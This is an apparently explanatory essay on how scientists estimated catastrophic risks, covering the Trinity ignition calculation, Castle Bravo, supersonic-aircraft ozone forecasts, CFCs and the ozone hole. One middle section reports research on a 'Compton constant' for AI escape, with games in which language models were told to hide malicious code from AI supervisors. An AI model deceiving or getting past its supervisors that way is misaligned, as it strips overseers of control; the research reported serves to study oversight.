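A better reason to doubt the ignition calculation came from a bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The device, code-named Castle Bravo, was the first deliverable hydrogen bomb the United States tested. According to a caption in a reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, its designers expected a yield of about six megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

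The designers had left out a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium, but they treated lithium-7 as more or less inert. A fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb had far more fuel than they had calculated.

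Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the test as an example of how a safety argument can fail. They say an argument can go wrong in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the arithmetic. At Bikini the theory was sound and the arithmetic may have been perfect, but the model was too narrow, even though this was a serious experiment by experts who knew that the stakes were high. (The paper describes the process missing from the model as the "decay" of lithium-7, but lithium-7 is stable and reacts only when something hits it.)

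The same community had produced LA-602 eight years earlier, and could have left a reaction out of that too.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The reader also has to consider the possibility that it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

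The vertical bar means "given that". In their example, the argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. They think disaster is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. The first term is then almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

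One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Some flawed papers are never retracted, although physics may well have a lower rate of flawed papers than medicine.

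The formula matters most when the reported probability is tiny. One physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify adopting that number as it stands. The same applies to the word "impossible" in the abstract of LA-602. That word sets the formula's first term to zero but does not change the second.

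Allowing for a mistake in the calculation raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the true risk could be much higher but can't be lower by more than one in a billion. If the reported risk were 30%, a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

### Does this weaken the ignition result?

For July 1945, it does to some extent. Few people had done the work, and nobody outside the project could check it. Say there was a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and one such flaw in a thousand would have hidden a real danger. The formula then gives a chance of one in 100,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 23,000 lives, not counting people who would have been born later.

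These inputs are guesses, and the answer is very sensitive to the second one, the chance that the air would burn if the physicists had made a mistake. If only one flaw in a million would have hidden a real danger, the expected loss falls to 23 lives. Estimating that chance requires evidence that does not rely on the physicists' own reasoning.

Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction, which gives a rough idea of the size of error to allow for. If LA-602 had understated the energy from fusion by the same factor, its lowest safety factor would have dropped from 1.6 to 0.64, and the radiation argument would have failed. With the later limit of 1 barn on the cross section, the safety factor would have dropped from 3.2 to about 1.3, which is still safe but not by much. An error of this size would hardly affect the argument from the shortage of energy, because a Trinity bomb had less than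 a millionth of the energy needed to start the reaction that makes magnesium.

The later checks also reduced the chance of a flaw. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. But the checks were not fully independent, because Breit's group and the Livermore physicists used largely the same theory as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. Repeating the work would therefore catch slips and omissions better than a fault in the theory itself. If the second argument fails in one of every ten cases where the first does, the chance that both fail rises to one in 1,000.

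But some of the later evidence did not depend on that theory. The nitrogen measurements replaced an upper limit with an observed value. Physicists also considered whether an important reaction had been overlooked, as one involving lithium-7 had been. The physicist McNally proposed a chain in which an alpha particle strikes nitrogen and makes oxygen-17, and a second alpha particle strikes the oxygen and releases a neutron. Batzel replied that experimenters had measured both steps, and that the cross sections were more than ten times too small to sustain a chain. Weapons designers also found it hard to start a large fusion reaction even in deuterium, a far better fuel than air.

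Humanity's survival of hundreds of atmospheric bomb tests since then is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the other outcome. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case for another collider, which had already been running for five years, failed to account for this problem. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a danger in that case. Bomb tests do provide some evidence that avoids the problem, because a nitrogen reaction that started and then died out would have added energy to the explosion, and people would have survived to measure it.

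Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warn that conservative assumptions do not protect against a bad model. This is a fair criticism of LA-602 taken alone, but it has little force against the full case against ignition by 1979. By then, several arguments would all have had to be wrong for ignition to be possible, and one of them had a safety factor in the hundreds of thousands. Some doubt remains, but it no longer justifies any action.

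### A "Compton constant" for AI

Tegmark returned to the subject twenty years later, with Engels and other colleagues. They propose that researchers estimate the "Compton constant", their name for the probability that a superhuman AI would escape human control. In the Guardian's report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate it themselves, arguing that it was not enough to say "we feel good about it" (also quoted in PC Gamer).

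The paper starts to develop a method for estimating whether supervision would work if a trusted AI supervised a somewhat stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, each with a supervisor and an opponent trying to get past it. In one, the opponent hides malicious behaviour in a computer program and the supervisor has to spot it. They scored the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They then worked out how the scores change with general ability. Every stage of supervision has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances of success. If three stages each work 90% of the time, for example, the whole plan works about 73% of the time.

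When the AI at the top was 400 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability, supervision succeeded in 9.4% to 51.7% of cases, depending on the game. The 51.7% came from a debate game in which a judge guessing at random is right half the time, so it is less encouraging than it looks. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark calculated a 90% danger from a highly advanced AI, which is close to the failure rate in two of the games.

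Risk also accumulates when people run it repeatedly. If each monthly round of supervision has a 1% chance of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control drops to half after 69 months, or less than six years.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simple, that the models were deceptive because the researchers told them to be, and that a game about escape is very different from a real one. They present the method as a first step, to be repeated in more realistic settings. It also may not describe anything that companies do. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such supervision schemes in production.

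The defence of rough numbers is that people often have to decide without good ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, destroyed in 1986 after engineers had given warnings that were not based on large statistical trials. It argues that imprecise and contested expert judgements are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is also a choice. That seems a good reason to take the danger seriously, but the numbers are still judgements rather than calculations. Engels and colleagues themselves note that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, thinks loss of control is the default outcome, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers the chance negligible. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10% to 20%.

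Model error also affects larger estimates differently. An argument might put the risk at 10% and be as likely as not to be flawed. If the risk would be 1% when the argument is flawed, the formula gives 5.5%, and if it would be 60%, the formula gives 35%. The correction can lower or raise the estimate, and its size depends almost entirely on what one believed without the argument.

The physicists of 1946 did not need to estimate a probability, because an upper limit on the cross section of nitrogen was enough. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an upper limit on what a system could do if it tried to escape, and an argument that its safeguards would hold even if it did all of that. Researchers have outlined safety cases for such safeguards, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated one for a powerful and possibly hostile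 AI. AI abilities also change with each new model, so researchers would have to replace even a good limit regularly.

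## 1970–1974: from supersonic aircraft to CFCs

When Teller worried about the atmosphere, he had a specific reaction to check, whereas the chemists who discovered the threat to the ozone layer first had to work out which reaction to check. Between 1970 and 1974 they suspected water vapour from supersonic aircraft, then nitrogen oxides from the same aircraft, then chlorine from a rocket, and finally the CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators.

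### How ozone forms and disappears

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). It makes up about three in every ten million molecules of the atmosphere (Rowland 1995, *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*). About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, 10 to 50 kilometres up. Ozone and ordinary oxygen together absorb all sunlight with wavelengths below 290 nanometres, the most energetic ultraviolet, before it reaches the ground.

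In 1930 the geophysicist Sydney Chapman explained the ozone layer with four reactions:

1. O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O
2. O + O₂ → O₃
3. O₃ + ultraviolet light → O₂ + O
4. O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

The third reaction breaks up ozone, but the freed oxygen atom usually joins another O₂ molecule and makes ozone again, so the main effect is to turn ultraviolet light into heat. This heat makes the stratosphere warmer with height. Warm air hardly mixes with cold air below it, so pollution that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years.

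Only the fourth reaction removes ozone for good, and it is slow. By the 1960s chemists knew that it was too slow to explain why the air didn't hold more ozone. Something else had to be destroying ozone, and there had to be very little of it, or instruments would have found it.

A catalyst fits that description, because it speeds up a reaction without being used up. Nitric oxide (NO) destroys ozone in two steps:

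- NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
- NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The two steps add up to Chapman's fourth reaction, since one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom have become two molecules of O₂. But the nitric oxide is back where it started and can attack another ozone molecule. Chlorine goes round in the same way:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

An appendix to a National Academies report defines "chain length" as the number of times a catalyst completes its cycle. With a chain length of 10,000, a gas at one part per billion can control the amount of ozone at ten parts per million.

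A chlorine atom at 30 kilometres is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. When it reacts with methane, it forms hydrogen chloride, which does not react with ozone. A hydroxyl radical (OH, a reactive fragment of a water molecule) can then free the chlorine. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in total. If it destroys about 1,000 each time before reacting with methane, that total implies that it is freed roughly 100 times before it drifts down to where rain can wash it out.

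### Five hundred supersonic aircraft

President Kennedy committed the US government to a supersonic passenger aircraft in 1963. By 1970 the government was paying for two prototypes of the supersonic transport, or SST, and expected the manufacturers to repay it from sales of 500 to 800 aircraft. The project had started a national argument, mainly about its cost, the country's priorities and sonic booms. *Advice and Dissent* quotes Senator Barry Goldwater, who accused the opponents of "scare techniques" and said that some of them had opposed the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946.

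The ozone layer became an issue late in the debate over supersonic transports (SSTs). In December 1970 Halstead Harrison published a calculation that water vapour from 500 SSTs would reduce the world's ozone by about 3%. Fragments of water molecules can destroy ozone catalytically, and many chemists then thought that these fragments were the main natural limit on the amount of ozone. A summer study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that year had also considered nitrogen oxides from the engines, and concluded that they "may be neglected".

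Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, had just published a paper that suggested otherwise, though he was studying the natural ozone layer, not aircraft. Soil bacteria give off nitrous oxide (N₂O), a gas unreactive enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where it breaks down and forms nitric oxide. Crutzen proposed that this nitric oxide was an important part of the natural balance of ozone.

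In March 1971 a government advisory board brought aircraft and atmospheric experts together in Boulder, Colorado. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991) describes the meeting. The aircraft experts expected 500 SSTs to burn 77 million tonnes of fuel a year about 20 kilometres up. For each kilogram of fuel, the engines would emit 1,250 grams of water and 42 grams of nitric oxide. Nobody mentioned Crutzen's proposal. At the end somebody moved that the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone "may not be neglected", and the meeting voted the motion down by a wide margin.

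Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, had measured in the 1940s how fast nitrogen oxides react with ozone, and he thought the meeting's conclusion was wrong. Nobody in 1971 could calculate how exhaust would spread through the stratosphere, but scientists had tracked radioactive debris from the bomb tests of 1961–62. It had spread about a thousand times further sideways than up or down and stayed up for years. Johnston therefore assumed that the exhaust would stay up for two years and spread evenly around the globe, in a layer whose depth he varied from 1 to 16 kilometres. He also cut the engineers' figure for nitric oxide by about two-thirds, to 15 grams per kilogram of fuel.

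The calculated ozone loss was between 3% and 23%, depending on the depth of the layer. If the exhaust collected along the main flight routes, the loss there might reach 50%. According to a 1983 estimate, the fleet Johnston assumed would have emitted about as much nitrogen oxide each year as the stratosphere receives naturally. Johnston's 1971 laboratory report, *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, concluded that the effect was very large and could not "be neglected".

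Johnston's argument is nearly the reverse of the one in LA-602, where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller showed that even the most dangerous assumptions gave a safe result. Johnston showed that the mildest assumption in his range still gave a loss too big to ignore. This refuted the claim that nitrogen oxides were negligible, but his range of 3% to 23% was too wide to give much idea of the actual loss.

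It also came too late to affect the aircraft. Johnston told Physics Today (1995) that Congress had decided against the SST by the time he finished. According to the Nobel Prize press release from the same year, the cancellation had causes other than the environmental risks. That slightly overstates the case, because sonic booms are an environmental problem and the water-vapour calculation may have swayed somebody. But concern about nitrogen oxides didn't stop the SST. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, and the 13 in service in 1991 were far too few to affect the world's ozone.

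### How the estimates changed

Scientists kept recalculating the effect of a large supersonic fleet for almost thirty years.

| Date of estimate | Calculated change in ozone | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | −3% to −23% | Johnston's first calculation |
| 1975 | −12% | A model that included winds and mixing |
| 1978–1980 | A small increase | New measurements of reaction rates |
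| 1982–1988 | About −10% | Better measurements of the same rates |
| 1991 | Almost zero | Reactions on the surfaces of particles |
| 1998 | −0.4% (northern hemisphere) | Surface reactions and much cleaner engines |

The estimate changed sign in 1978 because nitrogen oxides destroy ozone high in the atmosphere but help to make it lower down, through reactions with methane like those that produce city smog. Johnston and a student had put the altitude where destruction overtakes production at about 13 kilometres. New laboratory results then raised that estimate to above 20 kilometres, so the SSTs would have cruised where their exhaust made ozone. Using this result in a NASA assessment, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues calculated that 100 advanced SSTs would increase ozone by 0.03% to 0.12%, and saw no reason for concern. Chemists then remeasured the reactions more directly, and the estimated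 crossover returned to between 12 and 14 kilometres.

The later fall to almost zero had a different cause. While explaining the Antarctic ozone hole, chemists learned that reactions on the surfaces of tiny particles turn nitrogen oxides into nitric acid, which does not attack ozone. None of the earlier models of the aircraft's effect had included these reactions.

Part of the improvement by 1998 came from assuming cleaner engines. But *Harold Johnston Festschrift* (Johnston 2001) reports that seven groups of modellers found an average ozone loss of only 2.4% with engines that emitted about twice as much nitrogen oxide per kilogram of fuel as Johnston had assumed in 1971. Water vapour turned out to matter even less. In a 1989 model without nitrogen oxides, water from a full fleet reduced ozone by 0.09%, compared with Harrison's estimate of 3%.

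So the warning about the SST would have been close to a false alarm even if the fleet had flown. It was still reasonable in 1971. A National Academy of Sciences panel found Johnston's conclusions credible the following year, according to the headline of Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972). His range covered the uncertainties he knew about but did not account for the surface reactions, just as the calculations for Castle Bravo did not account for lithium-7. The damage also depends on the aircraft. Johnston cites very preliminary studies in which much faster, higher-flying planes did devastating damage to ozone.

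### What the government bought

Johnston's article appeared in *Science* in August 1971. Within months, Congress told the Department of Transportation to study how aircraft exhaust would affect the stratosphere, even though the United States was no longer building an SST. The resulting Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP) ran from January 1972 to 1975.

CIAP paid for instruments on the ground and on aircraft, balloons and satellites. Researchers used them to measure how nitrous oxide, nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide and nitric acid levels vary with height, in many cases for the first time. The results confirmed Crutzen's proposal and showed how much nitric oxide forms naturally in the stratosphere. Other teams measured reaction rates in the laboratory, and CIAP had specialists review the published rates and compile them into a single database for modelers. It also supported the first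 serious models that simulated how the chemistry of the stratosphere changes over time.

All this gave a scattered group of chemists, meteorologists and engineers a common problem. Broderick and Hard (1974) collected the papers from the programme's third conference, which had 45 invited papers and 20 unscheduled presentations.

CIAP also funded work that made sense only if the aircraft were coming. Its staff projected the growth of aviation to 2025 and recommended a 60-fold cut in the engines' nitrogen oxide emissions. One volume of its final report, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Economic and social measures of biologic and climatic change*, covered how to price the damage from stratospheric flight.

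Michael Prather and Robert Watson of NASA wrote in their introduction to Johnston's 1991 review that CIAP's assessment had to be regarded as inconclusive, because stratospheric science had advanced so much since. The programme's answer to Congress's question lasted less than two decades. Its measurements have lasted better, because later models still have to match, for example, the amount of nitric acid at 20 kilometres in 1974.

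### Chlorine from the Space Shuttle

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone were studying the Space Shuttle, which NASA planned to launch with solid-fuel rockets that give off hydrogen chloride. Volcanoes also emit some. They worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone through the cycle shown above, and they presented the result at a conference in Kyoto that year.

When the finding was made, no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere was known. The Shuttle would fly only occasionally, and it was unclear how much volcanic chlorine rose that high. Johnston and colleagues list the finding among CIAP's achievements, but Rowland connects it with the rockets and volcanoes. Both may be partly right, since the nitrogen cycle gave anyone studying the stratosphere in 1973 an obvious pattern to follow.

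### Lovelock's measurements

The large source was already in the air, and James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had measured it. He had invented a detector that could find minute traces of certain gases, and he used it to look for CFC-11 (CCl₃F), which has no known natural source. He found the gas in every air sample he took near his home in the west of Ireland. In 1971 he took the detector on the research ship *Shackleton* from England to Antarctica and found CFC-11 in every sample on the way.

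Lovelock measured about 70 molecules of CFC-11 for every trillion molecules of air in the northern hemisphere. When he multiplied the concentration by the size of the atmosphere, the total was close to all the CFC-11 ever made, so hardly any of it had left the atmosphere. Lovelock thought this would make the gas useful for tracing winds, and when he published the measurements in 1973 he wrote that such compounds posed no conceivable hazard.

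Lovelock's statement was sensible as far as breathing CFCs was concerned, since they are not very toxic and 70 parts per trillion is a tiny dose. But he mistakenly assumed that a gas that doesn't react near the ground never reacts. Three years earlier, Crutzen had shown that nitrous oxide is harmless near the ground but turns into a catalyst in the stratosphere, though Lovelock had no particular reason to connect that work to CFCs.

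### Where the CFCs go

Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements at a workshop in Florida in January 1972, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. F. Sherwood Rowland*. He wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. The Atomic Energy Commission had funded his research on radioactive tracers since 1956, and in 1973 he asked it to let him study CFC-11 as well. The commission agreed, provided he paid for the study with money from the radioactivity work. Mario Molina joined him that year as a postdoctoral researcher and chose the problem from several Rowland offered him. Neither man had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

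They started with how the lower atmosphere usually gets rid of a gas. Sunlight breaks up many coloured gases, but CFCs are transparent to all the sunlight that reaches the ground. Rain removes gases that dissolve in water, but CFCs hardly dissolve. Hydroxyl radicals attack most carbon compounds by pulling off a hydrogen atom, but the main CFCs have no hydrogen. The few measurements of seawater showed no sign that the oceans were absorbing much. CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they are so stable, and for the same reason nothing near the ground destroyed them.

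The molecules therefore wander until some of them reach about 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light with wavelengths of roughly 175 to 220 nanometres gets down that far, because it falls in a gap between the wavelengths that oxygen absorbs best and those that ozone absorbs best. It breaks the CFC molecule and releases a chlorine atom:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

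The rest of the molecule probably soon loses one or two more chlorine atoms. A CFC molecule at the very top of the atmosphere would last a few weeks at most. But only a small fraction of the molecules are high enough to break up, so Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last 40 to 150 years on average, depending on the type of CFC and how fast air mixes upwards.

They could calculate the future amount from this lifetime. If a gas lasts 50 years on average and factories make it at a steady rate, its level stops rising when the air holds 50 years' production. At the time, the air held about five years' production, so the level would rise tenfold, or thirtyfold if the lifetime was 150 years. But production had not been steady. American output of fluorocarbons had grown by 8.7% a year in the 1960s, fast enough to double in a little over eight years.

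Molina and Rowland sent their paper to *Nature* in January 1974, and it came out on 28 June. It compared CFCs with aircraft but made no forecast of its own for the percentage of ozone that CFCs would destroy. At the production rates of 1972, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the Earth. Another group had estimated that the same number of nitric oxide molecules from aircraft would cut ozone by 6%. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with oxygen atoms six times faster than nitrogen dioxide does, so chlorine could well be worse.

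Molina and Rowland warned that ozone loss would lag behind CFC production. CFCs already in the lower atmosphere would keep drifting upwards, so if anyone observed a loss of ozone, it would probably get worse for some time even after production fell. Recovery might take as long as the gases last. They also noted that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that "essentially nothing" was known about what chlorine might do on the surfaces of particles.

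### Did the aircraft make the discovery possible?

Johnston and colleagues credit CIAP with some of the concepts that Molina and Rowland used. This is a weaker claim than saying that research on supersonic aircraft, a threat that never materialized, made it possible to discover the threat from CFCs.

The dates and the funding don't support the strong version of this claim. Molina and Rowland's question came from Lovelock's measurements, and he built his detector independently of the SST. The Atomic Energy Commission funded their work. Crutzen had worked out the nitrogen cycle by studying natural ozone. CIAP published most of its findings in 1975, a year after the *Nature* paper. The Nobel press release describes Stolarski and Cicerone's chlorine cycle as one of two contributions on which Molina and Rowland based their conclusions, but according to Physics Today, Molina and Rowland learned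 of it from Johnston only after finishing their own studies. If so, they found the cycle independently, using reaction rates measured in laboratories.

The aircraft work helped Molina and Rowland, mostly in judging how serious their result was. They cited Johnston's 1971 article and the proceedings of CIAP's first conference, and took some reaction rates from a government survey of the kind that CIAP sponsored. They relied on five earlier papers for the speed at which air mixes upwards, and one of these also contained the 6% estimate for aircraft. They also thanked Johnston for a helpful discussion. Without this work, they could probably still have shown that CFCs release chlorine at 30 kilometres, but they would have found it harder to tell whether 50 million atoms per second was a lot.

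CIAP contributed more afterwards, when other scientists had to check the claim. In 1976 NASA took over the government's stratospheric research, and the National Research Council's *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft Project* (1998) confirms that the ozone work begun under CIAP continued there. Scientists had to add chlorine reactions to the rate database and the models, but they did not have to build either from scratch. The balloons and aircraft could carry new instruments. Some of the people also moved to the new work, including Watson, who had been a postdoctoral researcher with Johnston before he went to NASA.

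But CIAP's measurements had concentrated on nitrogen, and by early 1974 nobody had measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. The engine recommendations and air traffic forecasts did not help in assessing spray cans. CIAP's biological and economic studies of ozone loss would have been useful whatever the cause, but NASA dropped that part of the programme.

Research on CFCs transferred less well to aircraft. When aircraft companies became interested in supersonic travel again in the late 1980s, many of the models scientists had developed for CFCs divided the atmosphere into layers three kilometres thick. This was adequate for chlorine, which does its damage higher up, but much too coarse for aircraft, because moving the exhaust down by a single layer reduced the calculated ozone loss from 7.6% to 0.7%. Johnston thought it would take another two to four years of well-funded work before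 anyone could say how low a supersonic plane had to fly to be safe.

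## 1974 to today: the CFC forecast, the ozone hole and the treaty

Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper explained how CFCs would destroy ozone but did not estimate how much would be lost. Other scientists soon did, and the US National Academy of Sciences published estimates in 1976, 1979, 1982 and 1984. The Academy addressed roughly the same question each time, which was how far the world's ozone would fall before levelling off if factories kept releasing CFCs at about the rate of the 1970s. Levelling off would take a century or more because the gases last so long.

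| Year | Eventual ozone loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% (range 2–20%) | First estimate, including chlorine nitrate |
| 1979 | About 16.5% | A reaction that makes hydroxyl proved much faster |
| 1982 | 5–9% | Reactions that remove hydroxyl proved faster |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Further revisions of laboratory data |

The forecasts were so unstable because most chlorine in the stratosphere is inactive at any moment, held in hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Only the small remainder attacks ozone. If a new measurement lowered the estimated inactive share from 98% to 96%, the active share would double from 2% to 4%, and so would the predicted rate at which chlorine destroys ozone.

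The first setback to the forecast came from Rowland's own group, which reported early in 1976 that chlorine nitrate, formed when chlorine monoxide reacts with nitrogen dioxide, survives sunlight much longer than anyone had assumed. Some calculations of the ozone loss briefly fell close to zero, and the Academy postponed its report for several months while modellers added the molecule to their calculations.

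The estimate rose in 1979 because two chemists, Carleton Howard and Kenneth Evenson, had directly measured how fast nitric oxide reacts with a fragment called hydroperoxyl (HO₂). The rate was more than ten times the accepted value. The reaction produces hydroxyl, which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so a faster reaction made CFCs look worse. The same measurement had made supersonic aircraft look harmless. Chemists then found that hydroxyl reacts with nitric acid and a related compound faster than the models assumed. This left less hydroxyl to free the chlorine, and the estimate came down again.

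The Academy's central figure was unreliable, but all the later estimates of the same quantity fell within its original range of 2% to 20%.

The models agreed more closely on where the damage would occur. They predicted the largest losses at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, where sunlight makes plenty of the free oxygen atoms that the chlorine cycle needs. A large loss at that height would mean only a small loss overall, because most ozone lies far below it and the thinning would let more ultraviolet light through to make new ozone lower down.

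### The objections and the spray-can ban

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. The industry argued that until then the danger was only a hypothesis. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone or found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, and volcanoes and sea salt also put chlorine into the air.

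In 1974, it was fair to object that no one had detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. James Anderson detected it two years later with instruments dropped from high-altitude balloons. Other balloon samples showed that CFCs became scarcer with height, as expected if sunlight was breaking them up. The argument about sea salt was weaker, because rain washes nearly all of the salt out of the air before it can reach the stratosphere.

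Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone, but this was weak evidence that CFCs were safe. The models put the loss by the late 1970s at probably less than 1%, which natural variation could easily hide. Because of the delay that Molina and Rowland had warned about, waiting for a visible loss would make a larger one unavoidable.

In 1976 an Academy committee concluded that some regulation would almost certainly be necessary eventually, but advised waiting up to two years for better measurements. The argument for measuring before acting depends on getting an answer in time, which didn't happen here. The estimated ozone loss more than doubled by 1979 and then fell by about four-fifths.

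The government started drafting rules within weeks anyway. In March 1978 it banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, with exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. This was seven years before anyone published evidence of the ozone hole. Sweden, Norway and Canada introduced similar bans.

The ban on CFC sprays cost little, which made it easier to justify on uncertain evidence. Sprays accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to pumps or to hydrocarbon gases, which were flammable but cheaper. Many customers had already stopped buying the sprays.

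The early warning also had more effect than a ban on deodorant cans might suggest. World production of the two main CFCs was about the same in 1987 as in 1974. If it had kept growing at 8.7% a year, the American rate of the 1960s, it would have almost tripled. Growth would probably have slowed anyway, so the early warning probably accounts for only part of the difference.

After 1980 political interest faded. Estimates of future ozone loss were falling, and statisticians who examined the ozone records found no clear decline. The US Environmental Protection Agency had suggested capping all CFC production but dropped the idea. Meanwhile production grew again, because factories were using more CFCs in refrigeration, foams and electronics cleaning.

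### The measurements at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at its Halley Bay station since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of Earth measurements. This ozone record began more than fifteen years before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging ozone. Observers pointed an instrument at the sky and compared the intensity of two wavelengths of ultraviolet light, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly.

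They recorded the result in Dobson units, 100 of which would make a layer of ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure (NOAA, 2026). The October average at Halley Bay fell from about 300 units, or three millimetres, in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984.

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published these figures in *Nature* in May 1985. They had first suspected that their ageing instrument was faulty, but a replacement gave the same low readings. A third of the springtime ozone over the station had disappeared, mostly within a decade. The Academy's latest estimate was a global loss of 2–4% after a century or more.

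A NASA satellite had been recording the same thing. Its software flagged very low values as probable errors, and by the team's later account they had noticed the flags in 1984 but were still checking them, partly because the ground station at the South Pole had mistakenly reported normal ozone. Their data then showed that the thinning covered the whole continent. Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 units, a level that nobody had observed before 1979, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). The year's lowest reading fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. (These are lower than the Halley Bay figures because they come from the worst place on the worst day of each year.)

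So the hole was already forming around 1980, when governments were losing interest.

### Why no model had predicted it

Farman's team blamed chlorine, but the known chlorine cycle couldn't explain the ozone loss they saw. That cycle needs free oxygen atoms, and the weak spring sun makes very few of them at 12 to 20 kilometres, where most of the polar ozone was disappearing. According to the models, nearly all the chlorine at that height should have been inactive.

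Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed an answer in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986). In the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over the continent. The air cools below about −78 °C, and thin clouds form in the normally cloudless stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two inactive forms of chlorine react with each other:

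HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

As gases, these two molecules hardly react with each other. Chemists had seen them react on the walls of laboratory vessels, but had mostly regarded this as a nuisance. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes from the particle, and sunlight splits it into two chlorine atoms when the sun returns in August and September. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particle, so the air lacks the nitrogen dioxide that would otherwise turn active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate.

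That left the shortage of oxygen atoms. Luisa Molina and Mario Molina found in 1987 that chlorine monoxide can do without them:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (twice)
2. ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
3. Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → Cl + Cl + O₂

In total, two molecules of ozone become three of ordinary oxygen, and both chlorine atoms are free to start again.

This cycle also helps explain why the hole grew so suddenly. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide must meet for the cycle to run, so its speed depends on the square of their concentration. If active chlorine increases by half, ozone disappears 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the 1970s trend in a straight line would have missed this acceleration, even with measurements from Antarctica.

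The modellers had left out the cloud surfaces. Many of their models also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air with global average conditions, so those models had no polar winter. Molina and Rowland's 1974 caveat about particles did not lead anyone to look at the poles in time.

### The flights of 1987

In 1986 there were still two serious alternatives to the theory that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Some meteorologists thought changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, in which case CFCs might not be involved. Others suggested that a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which destroyed the ozone.

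Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo station in Antarctica that spring, and her team found a lot of active chlorine. They also found unusually little nitrogen dioxide, which counted against the solar explanation. In August and September 1987, NASA and other agencies sent two aircraft into the hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One of them, a converted spy plane, carried Anderson's chlorine monoxide detector at about 18 kilometres.

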